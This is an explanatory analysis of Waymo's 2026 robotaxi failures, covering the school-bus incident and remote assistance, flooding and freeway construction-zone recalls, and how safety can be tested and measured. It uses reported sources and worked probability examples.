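The decision to proceed was separate from the remote worker's answer. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere, so the car's software still does the driving and can treat the answer as one more piece of evidence. Suppose the software estimates a 90 percent probability that the signals are active, and workers answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, so there is still a 16 percent chance that the signals are active and children may be boarding. With an initial estimate of 50 percent, the chance would be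 only 2 percent.

At a 16 percent chance, the car should wait or ask a second person, because waiting takes perhaps half a minute. A planner that follows any single answer loses the protection of two independent judgements. The November update changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it. NTSB's account does not suggest that this trade-off played a part in January.

### What remote assistance can and cannot catch

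Remote workers can help a car that has stopped safely and needs information. After the Santa Monica collision with a child, a worker in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This kind of help still works if it comes several seconds late, but a car at 65 miles an hour travels 29 metres every second.

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong answers across a fleet. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. If the cars sent workers one question every 100 miles, workers would answer 20,000 a week, and a 1 percent error rate would mean 200 wrong answers. Most would be harmless, so the company needs stricter checks on the few questions where a wrong answer puts people in danger.

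A car requests remote assistance only if it first detects its own uncertainty. If it confidently misreads a closed lane as open, it won't send a request. Remote assistance therefore depends on recognising unfamiliar situations, an ability that out-of-distribution detectors still lack.

School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote workers. California has responded with rules that set standards for remote operations staff and expand data reporting, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

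### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its cars may slow for such water but not stop.

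Detection therefore worked, and the fault lay mainly in planning, because the software registered a possible danger but responded too weakly. Interpretation may also have contributed, since "potentially" too deep is a vague result. Cameras and lidar do not normally measure the depth of murky water, but a car can estimate it if its map includes road heights. For example, if the road at the water's edge is 40 centimetres higher than at the lowest point of the dip, the water at that lowest point is about 40 centimetres deep, provided that the road is still intact.

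Waymo does not explain why the defect was limited to faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping on such a road for a harmless puddle risks a rear-end collision. The same trade-off kept Ford's cruise control from braking for stationary objects.

### Freeway lanes that were closed

The second recall of 2026 concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering them. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

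Waymo writes that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, which suggests a fault in perception or in interpreting what the cameras saw. In the Bay Area, it says, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. More images of construction zones might help with the first problem but would do little for the second, which would be a planning fault.

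One passenger on such a trip wrote, in a post that SFist (2026) reprints, that his car drove through cones, accelerated to freeway speed among construction trucks and left the police behind. He was frightened, but his account fits Waymo's statement that cars could enter these zones "at speed".

The June remedy addressed both possible causes. The new software improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher among hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more ways for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

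The problem returned in November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back all the traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

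Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes both recalls and the ban. One recall covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the filing, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision.

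The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May in which a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. If this account is right, the car recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe also discarded useful evidence, in that case the pedestrian's tracking history.

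The table shows what Waymo did in each case. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles in the November recalls.

| Failure | Vehicles | First step | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April: no driving at times and places where faster roads are likely to flood | Still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 19 May: limits on freeway driving | 16 to 29 June: new software, plus better data on planned closures |
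| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 November: no driverless freeway rides | Still in development on 20 November |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November: new software |

### Keeping the car away from the problem

Three of the four first steps narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive. Engineers can impose such a restriction before they understand the cause of a failure, which is a big advantage over a software fix. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit driving near flood-prone roads.

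A restriction works only if someone can predict where and when the danger will arise. This is easy for a restriction on all freeways and harder for one on roads that may flood. Suppose roads in a city flood during 20 hours of the year, and weather warnings cover 18 of those hours along with 180 hours in which nothing floods. A company that suspends service during warnings loses 198 hours of service, and its cars still drive during two hours of flooding. CBS News reports that in May, after the first flood restrictions, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

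Planned roadworks can go on a map in advance, but a crash or a burst pipe can close a lane within minutes. California's new rules let officials declare a temporary no-entry zone during an emergency. Self-driving cars already in the zone must leave, and no others may enter. This helps only once officials have drawn the zone and the fleet has received the message.

School buses run to a timetable, so self-driving cars can avoid them by staying off the road at set times. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Wilkins reports that the district's police chief said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. The restriction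 would have prevented the incident on 12 January, which took place at 7:55 am.

The request was a large one, covering more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours, for an event that the district had recorded only once or twice a week on average. Waymo could also argue that passengers would switch to human drivers, who pass school buses too. But there were less drastic options than a complete stop. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* mentions putting safety drivers in the cars. A company could also plan routes around bus stops at those hours, or forbid its cars to pass a stopped school bus on a remote worker's word alone.

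Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to stop driving once it has proof that its software breaks traffic law. Waymo's decisions do not follow an obvious rule. It restricted freeway driving after six entries in Phoenix and again after seven in the Bay Area, but kept driving in Austin during school hours after 19 reported violations. In November it did not suspend freeway rides until the day of California's order, six days after the entries on Route 101. If AutoSpies has the dates right, three more incidents happened in between.

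### Why passing the known cases is not enough

Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release the school-bus update and began installing it on 5 November, after what it calls successful validation. It does not describe the tests. Six days gave its cars little time to encounter many school buses on the road, so the company probably relied heavily on simulation and replaying recorded events.

Replays can show that new software handles the cases that led to the fix. They are much weaker evidence that it fixes the whole class of failures, here driving past a stopped school bus, because different causes can produce the same violation. Suppose 95 percent of violations have one cause and 5 percent have another. The chance that 12 recorded violations include none with the rarer cause is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. An update could then pass all 12 replays without fixing the rarer cause.

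Engineers can widen the test by varying the recorded scenes, much as Fail2Drive changes one element of a route. For example, a bus can be ahead or oncoming, on three kinds of road, in four kinds of light, and with or without other cars passing it, which gives 48 scenes. Varying the scenes finds more faults than replaying 12 events, but it tests only the features that someone thought to vary.

A test of the driving software also has to include wrong, late and missing remote answers to reveal the failure of 12 January. A test that always supplied the correct answer would have counted that scene as a success, because the car stopped and asked.

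Road data can show whether a failure has become rare, but only slowly. If a car fails at one stopped bus in 10,000, a fleet needs to encounter about 30,000 stopped buses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. The count also starts again, at least in part, whenever the software changes, because even a routine update can introduce a fault, as one did with the school-bus fault.

A fix can also cause failures in other situations. Software that always waits for a school bus might block one that needs to get past. Ranking construction zones above other freeway hazards could make a car slower to avoid a swerving lorry. Regression tests therefore need to include the situations that engineers designed the old behaviour to handle.

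### How safe are the cars overall?

The fleet that had these failures has a low reported crash rate. In December 2025 Waymo claimed that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes and an 82 percent reduction in all crashes with injuries.

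Outside analyses broadly support the direction of these figures. NPR reports that Ars Technica and Understanding AI independently examined Waymo's safety claim and both support it. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the crash rate there could still have fallen if the distance driven more than tripled.

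The size of the advantage depends on the human benchmark. A fair benchmark counts human crashes in the same cities, on the same kinds of road and at the same level of severity, and allows for crashes that people never report. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and the police record 70, while a robotaxi company has 20 over the same distance and reports them all. The company's cars have 80 percent fewer crashes than the true human total, but only 71 percent fewer than the police figure. Correcting for the missing crashes is reasonable, but the result depends on an estimate of how many went unreported.

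The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would show a smaller advantage. For a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi, a comparison with taxi drivers would be even more useful.

Waymo began driverless rides on California's freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The figures it published that December, the oldest part of the record, must therefore come almost entirely from other roads and are little evidence of freeway safety. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Even a fleet that had driven 200 million miles without a death could have a true rate as high as 1.5 per 100 million miles, at 95 percent confidence, which is above the US average of about 1.2.

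Critics object more that crash rates miss dangerous driving when nobody happens to be in the way. CNN's June 2026 analysis, summarised in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, found hundreds of reported incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. CNN's count cannot show that the cars are worse than human drivers, because it includes no mileage and no matching count for humans, but it does record dangerous driving that crash rates miss.

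Suppose a fleet passes 50 stopped school buses in a year, and each time there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. The expected number of collisions is 0.05 a year, so the fleet would probably go many years without one. Its crash statistics would look the same with or without the fault, so nobody could use them to tell whether an update had removed it.

A better measure for this fault is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, compared with the rate for human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses, and the company says its updated cars do better, but its recall filing contains neither rate. The human rate may well be high, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. However, those drivers made separate decisions, whereas a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that has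 it, as when seven of them drove into Bay Area construction lanes on the same day.
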